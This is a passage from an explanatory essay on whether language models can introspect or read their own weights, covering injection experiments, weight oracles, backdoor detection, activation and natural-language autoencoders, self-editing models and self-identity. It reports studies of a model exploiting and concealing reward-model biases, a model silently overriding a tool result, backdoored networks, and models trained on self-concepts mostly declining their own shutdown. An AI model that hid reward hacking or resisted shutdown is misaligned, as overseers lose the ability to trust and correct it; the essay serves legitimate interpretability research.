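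The second condition matters less for usable self-knowledge, which doesn't depend on how a model arrives at a belief, though that can affect how long the belief stays true. A stored fact could become outdated after further training, while a simulation would change along with the behaviour. The GPT-4o that learned to answer more like Claude is some evidence of simulation, at least for short answers.

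### Clues in the input

Singh and colleagues' other criticism is that several experiments did not require access to the model's internal states. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to how Llama 3.1 8B's activations responded to them, then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label more sentences. Its success seemed to show that it could observe its own activations. But a simple classifier that Singh and colleagues trained only on the model's input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before any processing) matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

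Some of the original groups also matched differences in what the sentences meant, such as whether they described something morally wrong. Singh and colleagues made new groups that still depended on the activations but no longer matched any such difference. With these groups, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

They found a similar result with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). Models in that experiment judged how strongly they held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a text contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B sorted 48% of cases into the correct one of three groups. A classifier that saw only two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57% right.

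Aoki and colleagues removed clues in the text by keeping it the same. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without revealing that the score measured how positive the sentence looked in the model's activations. The model could raise the score only by changing something internal. Four open models showed some statistically significant effects, but these were small and varied between models and datasets. In one set of tests, the measured positivity rose over the turns whether the researchers rewarded it, rewarded the opposite or gave random scores. The experiment therefore gave no reliable evidence that the models could use feedback about their internal states to control those states.

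### Injected concepts

Another way to make sure that the input contains no clue is to change the activations directly. Researchers first find a direction that stands for a concept, for example by averaging a model's activations when it reads the word "sushi" and subtracting its average for other words. They then add this direction while the model processes a text. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, write the step as

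$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, r\, \hat{v}$$

Here *h*ₜ is the activation vector for token *t*, *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, *r* is the typical length of an activation vector, and α is the strength. With α = 4, the added vector is four times as long as a typical activation vector.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds on some trials, and asked what they detected. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), the models sometimes detected that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the injected concept. Anthropic's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so they weren't simply claiming to detect something every time.

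The models raised no false alarms, which shows that they could distinguish an injection from an ordinary trial, but doesn't show what they were responding to. Lindsey's experiment had only those two kinds of trial, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" were always true together. Singh and colleagues added a third kind, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi and related everything to it.

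Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, so they used open models and chose, for each one, the layer and strength at which it detected injections best. With Lindsey's two options, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced the pattern he had reported, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "the text is manipulating me" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern but failed the three-way test.

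Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that their models could tell that a concept had been injected but could not reliably identify it. Singh and colleagues add that when the models guessed, they often defaulted to common words.

An ability to notice oddities might still be useful, for instance if it made a model check its work. Some evidence also connects this ability to reports about normal processing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that attention heads involved in reporting artificial disturbances contributed moderately to reports of signals that arise without interference. The circuit for reporting these natural signals may therefore include the circuit for reporting artificial disturbances.

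### Silent answers and shaken confidence

Ferrara's experiment was the largest of these, with more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He altered a model's activations while it processed questions from standard tests, and asked it whether its computation had changed. As controls, he used sham runs, in which he changed nothing, and runs in which he pushed the activations in a random direction. A separate copy of the model also judged each case from the text alone.

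Three models show how differently the same failure can look. The figures are the share of readable answers that reported a change:

| | Real change | Sham | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 7% | 5% | 38% |

Mistral reported a change in nearly every run with a real change, but also in nine out of ten sham runs. This small difference nearly disappeared in a larger set of 3,646 pairs. GLM-4 reported the random change far more often than the targeted one, possibly because the random change did more damage. For most models, Ferrara matched the two changes in size but not in effect. According to the documentation for his software, *OWMI*, only Qwen had a closely matched random control.

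Suppose we pair an altered run with a sham run and guess that the altered one is the run in which the model seems surer of a change, tossing a coin if there is no difference. Over 11,216 pairs from Qwen and Mistral, we would be right about 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. If unreadable answers count as reports of no change, the result is slightly worse than guessing.

Qwen's confidence contained some information about whether a change was real, although its yes-or-no answers contained none. It answered "no change" on all 190 runs with a readable report, but its average confidence in that answer was 62% after a real change and 86% after a sham. Given one run of each kind, picking the one with lower confidence as the altered run would be right 64.7% of the time.

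This is the best of eight results, and Ferrara did not correct for picking the best. GLM-4's confidence separated the two kinds of run only 57% of the time. The signal also need not be a report about the change, because damage to a network's activations might make it less sure of everything. A fair test would also ask for the model's confidence in unrelated facts, to see whether it falls by the same amount. Still, if a system became less confident whenever something disturbed it, it could use that drop as a warning.

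The models' activations contained far more information about the alterations than their answers did. A simple classifier that read the activations recognised altered runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At later layers it made no errors on the 48 examples held back for testing. Ferrara then trained an adapter for Qwen on 400 altered and 400 sham runs. With the adapter, Qwen correctly identified all 100 new alterations and raised no false alarms on 100 shams. The training evidently taught Qwen to report information it already had.

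### The choice of layer

Testing a model at only one layer can badly underestimate it, which is a reason to be careful with negative results. Rubin and colleagues showed a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked which it was, so that guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, an open model, was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later at the same strength relative to normal activations.

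Ferrara's main tests altered only layer 16. He also tried six depths with three of his models and found no detection at any of them. But he asked whether anything had changed, and that question invites the same yes or no every time in a way that asking which sentence changed does not.

A high score also doesn't necessarily show that a model has a general ability to inspect its own computation. Early in training, when OLMo itself was still guessing which sentence had been altered, a classifier could find it from OLMo's activations with 98.3% accuracy. Even before training began, when the weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. In almost any network of this design, a change at one point in the text leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens, and a model only has to learn to use that trace to name the altered sentence.

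### Training models to explain themselves

Training can make a model give reports it would not otherwise give, as with Ferrara's adapter. Singh and colleagues cite another Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, that learned to detect 95.5% of injections without false alarms. They don't count such results as evidence that models introspect naturally, since the training may install a detector for one task.

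Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations, including what their internal features respond to and which parts of the computation affect which others. They found that models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, and took this as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to architecture, since a network's layers already work with its own internal format, whereas a different model must first learn to translate it.

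That explanation seems plausible, and not having to translate is still a useful advantage. If the explanation is right, the advantage might shrink if the outsider had enough practice. *Interventional Training* proposes a test of this kind, in which a different model is trained to predict the first model's answers about its own internal signals. The paper reports that its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without special training.

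### Using weights without reading them

All of this self-knowledge comes from running a network, whereas the argument that weights are too illegible to matter concerns a network that receives the weights as input. That argument is therefore equally strong whether the models here have perfect privileged access or none.

These experiments also don't show that reading the weights would help. They do provide a baseline, since a network with its weights file would have to describe and predict its own behaviour more accurately than the same network does when simply asked. That baseline leaves plenty of room for improvement. GPT-4o's trained reports left almost half the variation in its decision weights unexplained, and no model could predict the outcome of a long piece of writing. But the missing information may be no easier to find in the weights. The trace that Ferrara's classifier picked up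 was in the activations, which a weights file doesn't contain.

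## Which tools make weights readable, and how much do they recover?

An agent with its own weights file and a computer could pass the weights to a model trained to read them, or run the network and study what happens inside. Of the tools below, only the Weight Oracle takes weights as input, and the rest work only while the network is running.

| Tool | Input | Output | Do the weights have to run? |
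|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Oracle | Rows of weights and a question | Short answers from a fixed list | No |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | An installed change in weights and a question | A topic or a headline | Yes |
| Imprint Reader | An installed change in weights and a general request | A free description | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A short list of active features | Yes |
| Attribution graph | Features active on one input | Estimated influences on one output | Yes |
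| Activation Oracle | Activations and a question | A free answer | Yes |
| Natural-language autoencoder | One activation vector | A few short paragraphs | Yes |

### A model trained to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, to read the weights of much smaller networks. Each of these networks took four tokens as input and assigned them to one of ten classes. It had about 2,000 weights, not counting its embedding table, which Qwen did not receive.

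The oracle receives each row of a weight table as one token instead of as written digits. A small trained layer converts the row's 8 or 16 numbers into the 2,048 numbers that Qwen uses to represent a token, and adds a label for the table that the row came from. A table of 128 weights therefore takes up 16 tokens, compared with about 330 in the most compact text format that Kundu measured.

The researchers first taught the oracle to compute weighted sums, the basic operation in any network. It did no better than chance for about 2,000 training steps, and then its accuracy jumped to about 92%. Without the labels, it never learned to compute the sums.

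They next asked it to simulate a whole block of the target network in one forward pass, and its accuracy stuck at 45%. The block computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h)$$

where *h* is the block's input, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weight tables, and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The block only adds a correction to its input. Suppose that *h* is (3, 1), that the correction is (0.5, 0.8), and that the class depends on which number is larger. The output is (3.5, 1.8), so anyone who ignored the weights and simply looked at *h* would still get the class right. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier using only *h* was right 45.1% of the time. The oracle had learned this shortcut and was not using the block's weight tables.

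The researchers solved the problem by splitting up the work. The oracle now makes five passes for each pass of the target network, one for each multiplication by a weight table. Ordinary code does everything in between, including combining the steps, which had been the difficulty. With this help, the oracle predicted the output of networks it had never seen with 99.0% accuracy. As the researchers point out, an ordinary program could do the multiplications exactly, so the simulation has no practical use, but it shows that a language model can learn to use weights it receives as input.

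The oracle also had about 1.5 million times as many weights as the networks it read, an advantage a network reading itself would not have. Kabra and colleagues expect their method to require too many resources beyond a few million weights. *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, a set of informal notes by iter.ca, calculates that Llama 3.1 8B's context window of 131,072 tokens would hold only 6.7% of its 8 billion weights, even if each token could carry 4,096 weights. Training such a reader would also require many large networks that somebody already understands, which nobody has.

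### Looking for backdoors

Researchers can build faults into small networks and so know the right answers, which avoids the shortage of training examples. Kabra and colleagues trained a second version of the oracle on about 4,400 small networks, some normal and some with harmless faults, such as neurons that always output zero. This version learned to answer 17 fixed questions, including "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?"

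The researchers then tested the oracle on backdoors, a kind of fault it had not been trained on. A backdoor is a hidden response to a secret trigger. In these networks, the trigger was a single token that always produced the same class. The oracle answered 13 questions about each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, and a formula combined its answers into an anomaly score.

The usual measure for such a test is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The oracle reached 0.93 on the standard backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. The table breaks down the mixture result by type and compares the oracle with a hand-designed statistic based on the weight matrices that carry information through the attention heads.

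| Type of backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the trigger in first place | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but much weaker | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in last place, mostly bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The statistic was slightly better than the oracle at finding the backdoor it suited, but useless against two of the others. The oracle was of some use against every backdoor, though never excellent, and that consistency matters more to someone who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect.

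Its false alarms are a bigger problem. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, then out of 10,000 networks it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 1,980, so about 95% of its alarms would be false.

The oracle also does not find the trigger or work out what the backdoor does. Kabra and colleagues describe it as detecting statistical signs that tend to accompany a backdoor. Learning to simulate networks beforehand did not help overall, and lowered its score on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. The researchers did not test whether a smaller detector without a language model would do as well after the same training.

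### Putting a change in weights into words

A change in weights may be easier to describe than a whole network, because much less has happened. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning ("diff" is short for "difference"). It works as follows:

1. The researchers train thousands of adapters for one language model. Each makes the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message begins with a secret code.
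2. They train one further adapter, which I will call the reporter here only in the sense of its job: with it added, a changed model should answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
3. They add the reporter to models with changes that it never met in training, and ask the same question.

The reporter trained on 4,660 of these changes, and the researchers tested it on 100 others. They repeated the experiment with models trained on news stories about a single event, where the task was to give the headline. Another language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. These are the scores for Qwen3 4B:

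| | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Simply asking the changed model | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| With the reporter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| With the reporter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each reporter was very good at its own task and nearly useless at the other. However, the topic reporter also worked on a kind of trigger that was new to it, an invisible character in place of the code, scoring 4.66.

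In a separate test, Goel and colleagues trained reporters to name the secret code's three digits, but the reporters failed on all 100 changes for each of five models. The researchers suggest that a model only has to start producing a behaviour to report it, but would have to work backwards from whatever detects the trigger to report the trigger. They call this explanation partly speculation. If they are right, a loan-screening model might be able to report that it sometimes approves everyone, but not which phrase on the form causes this.

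Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) set a harder task in *Imprint Reader*. They trained a copy of Qwen3 14B to describe weight changes that each added one fact or behavioural tendency to the original model. They temporarily added each change to the copy's own weights and asked it what it had learned, without hinting at the subject. In a quarter of the training cases, the change was zero or random noise, and the right answer was that it had learned nothing. Without such cases, a model can easily end up inventing a description for every change.

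The reader rarely succeeded. Its Pass@100, the share of changes for which at least one of 100 attempts was correct, was 2% for facts and 16% for behaviours. An agent that didn't already know the answer would also have to pick out the correct attempt.

The reader did respond to the particular change it was given. Each token of the correct description was about 13% more probable with the matching change installed than with another change of the same type. Chen and colleagues used this weak signal without needing a description. They used the reader to calculate which rows of weights in the original Qwen mattered to the statement that the model had learned to refuse harmful requests. Setting 0.5% of the eligible rows to zero raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen refused from 57.9% to 64.1%. With the opposite statement, the share fell to 55.4%. The same calculation on an untrained copy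 did not separate the two statements. The effects are modest, and the study identified refusals using a list of stock phrases, but the results suggest that information about weights can guide an action without being put into words.

### Reading a change or running it

The Weight Oracle receives a network's weights as input, as it would receive a text, and does not use them as its own weights. In the other two methods, the weight change becomes part of the model that describes it and is not included in the input.

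When someone installs the basketball change and asks the model for its topic, the changed weights may shift the model's activations towards basketball, and the reporter may only have learned to name whatever is unusually active. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their method works mainly on weights or on activations. Either way, its high scores, like accurate self-predictions, do not refute the argument that a list of weights is illegible.

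They may still matter for self-knowledge, since a network's own weights are always installed. Goel and colleagues ask whether a larger version of their method could let an unchanged model answer questions such as which of its behaviours would most concern its creators. But the reporter is itself a change in weights, so adding it alters the model being asked about, and they acknowledge that it could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe.

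### Features and graphs

The remaining tools work on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo superposition. It learns a long list of directions from many examples, then rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of those directions.

In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, wheels had the direction (1, 0) and fur had (−0.5, 0.87). If the neurons are at 0.5 and 0.87, a sparse autoencoder that has learned these directions can split the activations into one unit of wheels and one of fur, because the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). A person or another model must then work out what each direction stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most. Concepts that were missing or rare in the training examples may not get their own direction.

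An attribution graph estimates how much each feature active on one input contributed to one output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one to study a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. They gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", from Claude's own earlier calculation, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92", from the tool's result. Explaining the answer to a different prompt would require a new graph.

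### Asking questions about activations

An Activation Oracle answers questions in ordinary language, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list. The oracle is a further-trained copy of the target model. Researchers add activations from the target to placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about the target's instructions and predicting the words just before or after the activations.

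One test of the oracles used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The secret words did not appear in the text the models were processing, so the information must have come from their weights. Running a network can bring a fact stored in its weights into its activations, where a tool can find it.

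*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with these tools. The oracles invent details, they give answers too vague to be wrong, and they can succeed by text inversion, which means working out from the activations what text the model was reading and then answering as anyone with that text could. Better training data and other changes raised the score on the researchers' own tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the researchers describe the gain in capability as marginal.

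Asking repeatedly raises accuracy further. On the secret-word task, the improved procedure was 46.6% accurate before repeated asking. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but the oracle answered in only 19.4% of cases. An agent could use such a tool if it can do without an answer most of the time.

How much an oracle appears to recover also depends on how researchers score its answers. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, because it nearly always answered "no". But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when the model was sycophantic, and scoring that probability instead gave an AUROC of 0.83. Ferrara found a similar pattern in Qwen's confidence.

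### From activations to text and back

Unlike an Activation Oracle, a natural-language autoencoder doesn't need training questions with known answers. It uses two models that start as copies of the target model and train together. The verbalizer turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor predicts the vector from those paragraphs alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original vector, the higher the verbalizer's reward.

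The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average of all the vectors. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the result is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got results between 0.6 and 0.8 with three Claude models.

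A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements are true. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found instead that unsupported details increased during standard training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. The increase was smaller with the paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, which trains on the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation.

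The tool is also slow because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Agents that choose their own tools

In most of these experiments, people decided what to examine and which tool to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also let an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 make those decisions. The agent had to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. This Haiku had been trained on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training. One such bias was scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training had taught Haiku to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

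The agent could talk to Haiku and, in different versions of the experiment, use a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or a search through the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting errors in how it was graded. With the natural-language autoencoder, the agent could do this without seeing any training data. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer, applied the tool to that answer and found references to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected Haiku's odd habits.

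The agent did better when it could search only the early training data than when it could search all of it, because with all the data it mostly looked in the later stages and missed the documents about the study. The natural-language autoencoder did not help it find significantly more of Haiku's individual habits.

The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. A version trained at a later layer did not mention the general idea of such biases. An agent investigating an unfamiliar network, including itself, would not have earlier work to guide its choice of layer. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights contained Haiku's knowledge of the fictional study, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights instead of the activation.

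Other systems and proposals have designs that are ahead of their evidence. In *KnowThyself*, by Prasai, Du and colleagues (2026), a language model rewords a user's question and an agent sends it to a suitable interpretability module. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* is a research agenda for an agent that would form a hypothesis about an error, locate its cause, compare possible edits to the network, apply one and test for side effects. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, by Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), proposes having a model explain itself in conversation with a person. They warn that this could miss important behaviour if the model is deceptive, and recommend direct inspection where safety is critical.

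### Checking what a tool reports

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a natural-language autoencoder's explanation can contain enough information for the reconstructor to recover an activation and still describe that activation wrongly. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the explanation is correct. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a king named Jungjong" whenever a text concerns Korean records, whether or not the text mentions him. The reconstructor can learn that this phrase means Korean records, so even a false mention of the king helps it recover the right activation.

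*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test of whether reconstruction quality distinguishes true accounts of an activation from false ones. The true account gave a better reconstruction than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. However, it beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims made false only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), an audit of 1,517 claims from a publicly released autoencoder, likewise describes cases in which the reconstruction depended on wording whose content was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so they too consider this effect a weak test of any single claim.

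A good check therefore needs evidence that does not come from the tool's own score. Suppose that a tool reports that a loan-screening model rejects applicants with a gap in employment. An agent could test this in several ways:

1. **Try the tool where the answer is known.** The agent can train one copy of the model to penalise gaps and another to ignore them. The tool should report the tendency only in the first. Goel and colleagues built their changes in weights for this purpose.
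2. **Remove the information.** If the tool gives the same report with random weights or with activations from another model, it is guessing from the question. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses such a swap, keeping the possible answers fixed while changing the activation.
3. **Measure the best shortcut.** A score of 45% looked like partial success for the Weight Oracle until its makers found that ignoring the weights gave 45.1%.
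4. **Test new behaviour.** The agent can run the model on fresh pairs of applications that differ only in the gap.
5. **Change the supposed cause.** If a feature for gaps drives the rejections, weakening it should reduce them more than a random change of the same size does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the last of these to a poem. The tool's explanation suggested that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

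Agreement between tools is weaker evidence if the tools have a common origin. The verbalizer, the reconstructor and the Activation Oracle all start as copies of the model they describe, so an error in that model could appear in all three. Repeated answers from one tool can also share an error. When at least eight of ten answers agreed on the secret word, about one accepted answer in 18 was still wrong. The paired loan applications do not depend on these copies, because they test the model's own decisions, which are the behaviour the report describes.

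## Does access to its weights change how an agent must model itself?

Tools can recover some facts from a network's weights. Whether they also move the Cartesian boundary depends on what that boundary is, and the phrase can mean at least three things:

| If the boundary limits | Listing the weights | Studying them with tools | Overwriting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows about itself | Leaves it intact | Wears it away by degrees | Leaves it intact, unless the agent learns from the result |
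| What can alter the agent's thinking | Leaves it intact | Leaves it intact | Breaches it |
| What the agent's model of the world includes | Leaves it intact | Moves it only if the agent recognises the weights as its own | Moves it only if the agent recognises the weights as its own |

The argument that an agent's access to weights it can't interpret changes nothing rests on the assumption that the boundary moves only when the agent learns something. That assumption is false if the boundary limits what can alter the agent.

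### Knowledge and causes

A network that has access to its weights file but hasn't read it knows no more about itself than it did before, just as Alexei, the man playing the video game, would learn nothing from a scan of his own head in a sealed envelope. Each fact the network extracts with tools, such as which attention heads copy text, adds a little to what it knows, but like Emmy, the embedded agent, it can never contain a complete model of itself.

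No real computer has ever been sealed off from outside causes. Engineers can replace a network's weights, and a memory fault can corrupt them. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes the same point about people. Eating certain mushrooms changes how a person thinks, and an anvil dropped on the head destroys the brain they think with. Write access lets a network's own output change the process that chooses its later output, even if the network understands none of its weights.

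Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 edit themselves. The 9-billion-weight version made an edit that cut accuracy on new math problems from 47.5% to zero, which closely resembles the anvil case. However, the model edited a copy while its own weights stayed fixed throughout the session, so the damage fell on its successor.

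When the 27-billion-weight version repaired a damaged copy of itself, Fan and colleagues compared it to an injured animal that recovers. A surgeon operating on a twin would be a closer comparison, because an undamaged model did all the reasoning.

Engineers can therefore restore a causal boundary by deciding what a network may access and when its edits take effect. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents in general as divided this way, with a trained core that exchanges symbols with ordinary software, which handles much of the control. Brains, by contrast, mix prediction and control at every level. Separating the core from the software makes agents easier to build and govern, but it also creates bottlenecks and sensitivity at the interface.

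### Finding the right file

If the boundary is a feature of the agent's model of the world, the agent also needs the bridge hypothesis that the file is its own. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *What "I" Means, Technically*, illustrates why this matters with an example from the philosopher John Perry. Anyone can believe that John Perry is making a mess in a supermarket and do nothing about it, but Perry has a reason to clean up once he believes "I am making a mess."

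A file's name is weak evidence of which model an agent runs on. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), providers routinely offer the same weights under several names. Different weights can also be sold under the same name. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) checked 96 services offering 13 open models and found one that sold Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. An agent on that service that used the label to find its own weights would have opened Meta's file instead of Google's. It would have done better to trust its own answer, since the model correctly called itself Gemma 4.

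Parikh identified models by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell." Suppose one model has answered "petrichor" six times out of eight and another never has. Parikh adds 0.1 to each count, so that a model isn't ruled out just because it hasn't given an answer before. If the model being identified then says "petrichor", the odds favour the first model by 6.1 to 0.1, or 61 to 1. With forty answers, the test picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Parikh designed it for customers and auditors, but an agent could run a candidate weights file and compare its answers with a log of the agent's own.

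A match would show only that the file is close. Of the 92 services that matched their label, 18 still answered differently from other services running the same model. Such differences have several possible causes, each of which could make a correct reading of the weights wrong about the running system.

One is compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counted the answers that changed between right and wrong after compression. With one 4-bit method, 8 to 16% changed on a hard multiple-choice exam and 3 to 6% on an easier test. If 50 answers in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 50 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) therefore warns that equal accuracy can hide large differences in behaviour. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the precision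 also systematically shifts a model's safety decisions. A network that learned from the full file that it refuses certain requests might be wrong about the compressed version that is answering.

In the same work, two copies at the same precision gave identical outputs. A network trying to predict its own behaviour can therefore read any exact copy, but which copy it edits matters because the others stay unchanged.

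Other influences may be outside the main file. An adapter that makes a loan-screening model stricter can be stored in a separate file, and a provider can add instructions to every request. In Parikh's tests, asking Grok 4.7 for today's date used 1,247 billed input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Parikh couldn't see what the extra text contained. In a smaller experiment, adding a one-line instruction to 14 models made them 6 to 16 percentage points harder to identify.

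The surrounding software matters too. When a conversation gets too long, many agents' software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, Waites (2026) deliberately triggered compaction and then asked the agent whether it had happened. The agent said no, and insisted that the summary, which it described accurately, was a briefing it had received at the start. After Waites added one line to its input giving the number of compactions, the agent answered correctly. This is a single anecdote, but it shows a kind of self-knowledge that studying the weights could not supply, because compaction did not change them.

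Even with the right weights, adapter and instructions, the next answer may be uncertain. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should never vary. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B nevertheless gave 80 different responses in 1,000 runs. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. A network could at best learn from its weights file how likely each answer is.

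### What a model calls "I"

There may be no fact in the weights file about whether the agent is the weights, the running process or something else. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. They taught one version of each model to identify as its weights, another as the running process, and others as their objective, preferences or model family. The dialogues stated when each kind of self would end but included no wish to avoid that ending.

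Hao and Ho then told the models about another deployment with the same weights, conversation, objective and preferences. They asked whether it was the same self, and whether the model would approve its own shutdown if a substitute took over its work:

| Trained to identify with | Calls the identical deployment itself | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
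| Nothing in particular | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its objective | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

A small amount of training thus changed what the models counted as themselves, and their choices changed to match. The answers were multiple-choice and about imaginary situations, so they don't show what a model would do with real control over its files. Each model had also gone through a single training run.

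In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, so he would choose none of the options in the table. The forum post *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* compares these entities to an online shopping cart, which persists even though no single machine holds it, and reports that Jonathan Birch rejects this account. If Chalmers is right, a weights file describes machinery that many such entities share.

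A model can also recognise its own writing without knowing anything about its weights. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B can pick out its own text from a sentence or two, but it mainly recognises the assistant character that its later training created. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found an internal marker that distinguishes a model's own messages from other people's. No model could recognise its own messages without this marker, but six models had it and still couldn't recognise theirs.

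An agent predicting its next answer has to identify everything that produces that answer, including the weights, any adapter, the instructions and the settings. It can call that collection "I" for convenience without settling what "I" refers to. That question matters more when the agent decides what to protect or copy.

### Acting on a forecast

An agent can also make a reading of its weights out of date by using it. In one session, Fan and colleagues gave the 27-billion-weight model a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. In a first round of math problems, 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, although 96% of the finished ones were right. If nothing changed, the model could predict that about four in five of its future answers would also run out.

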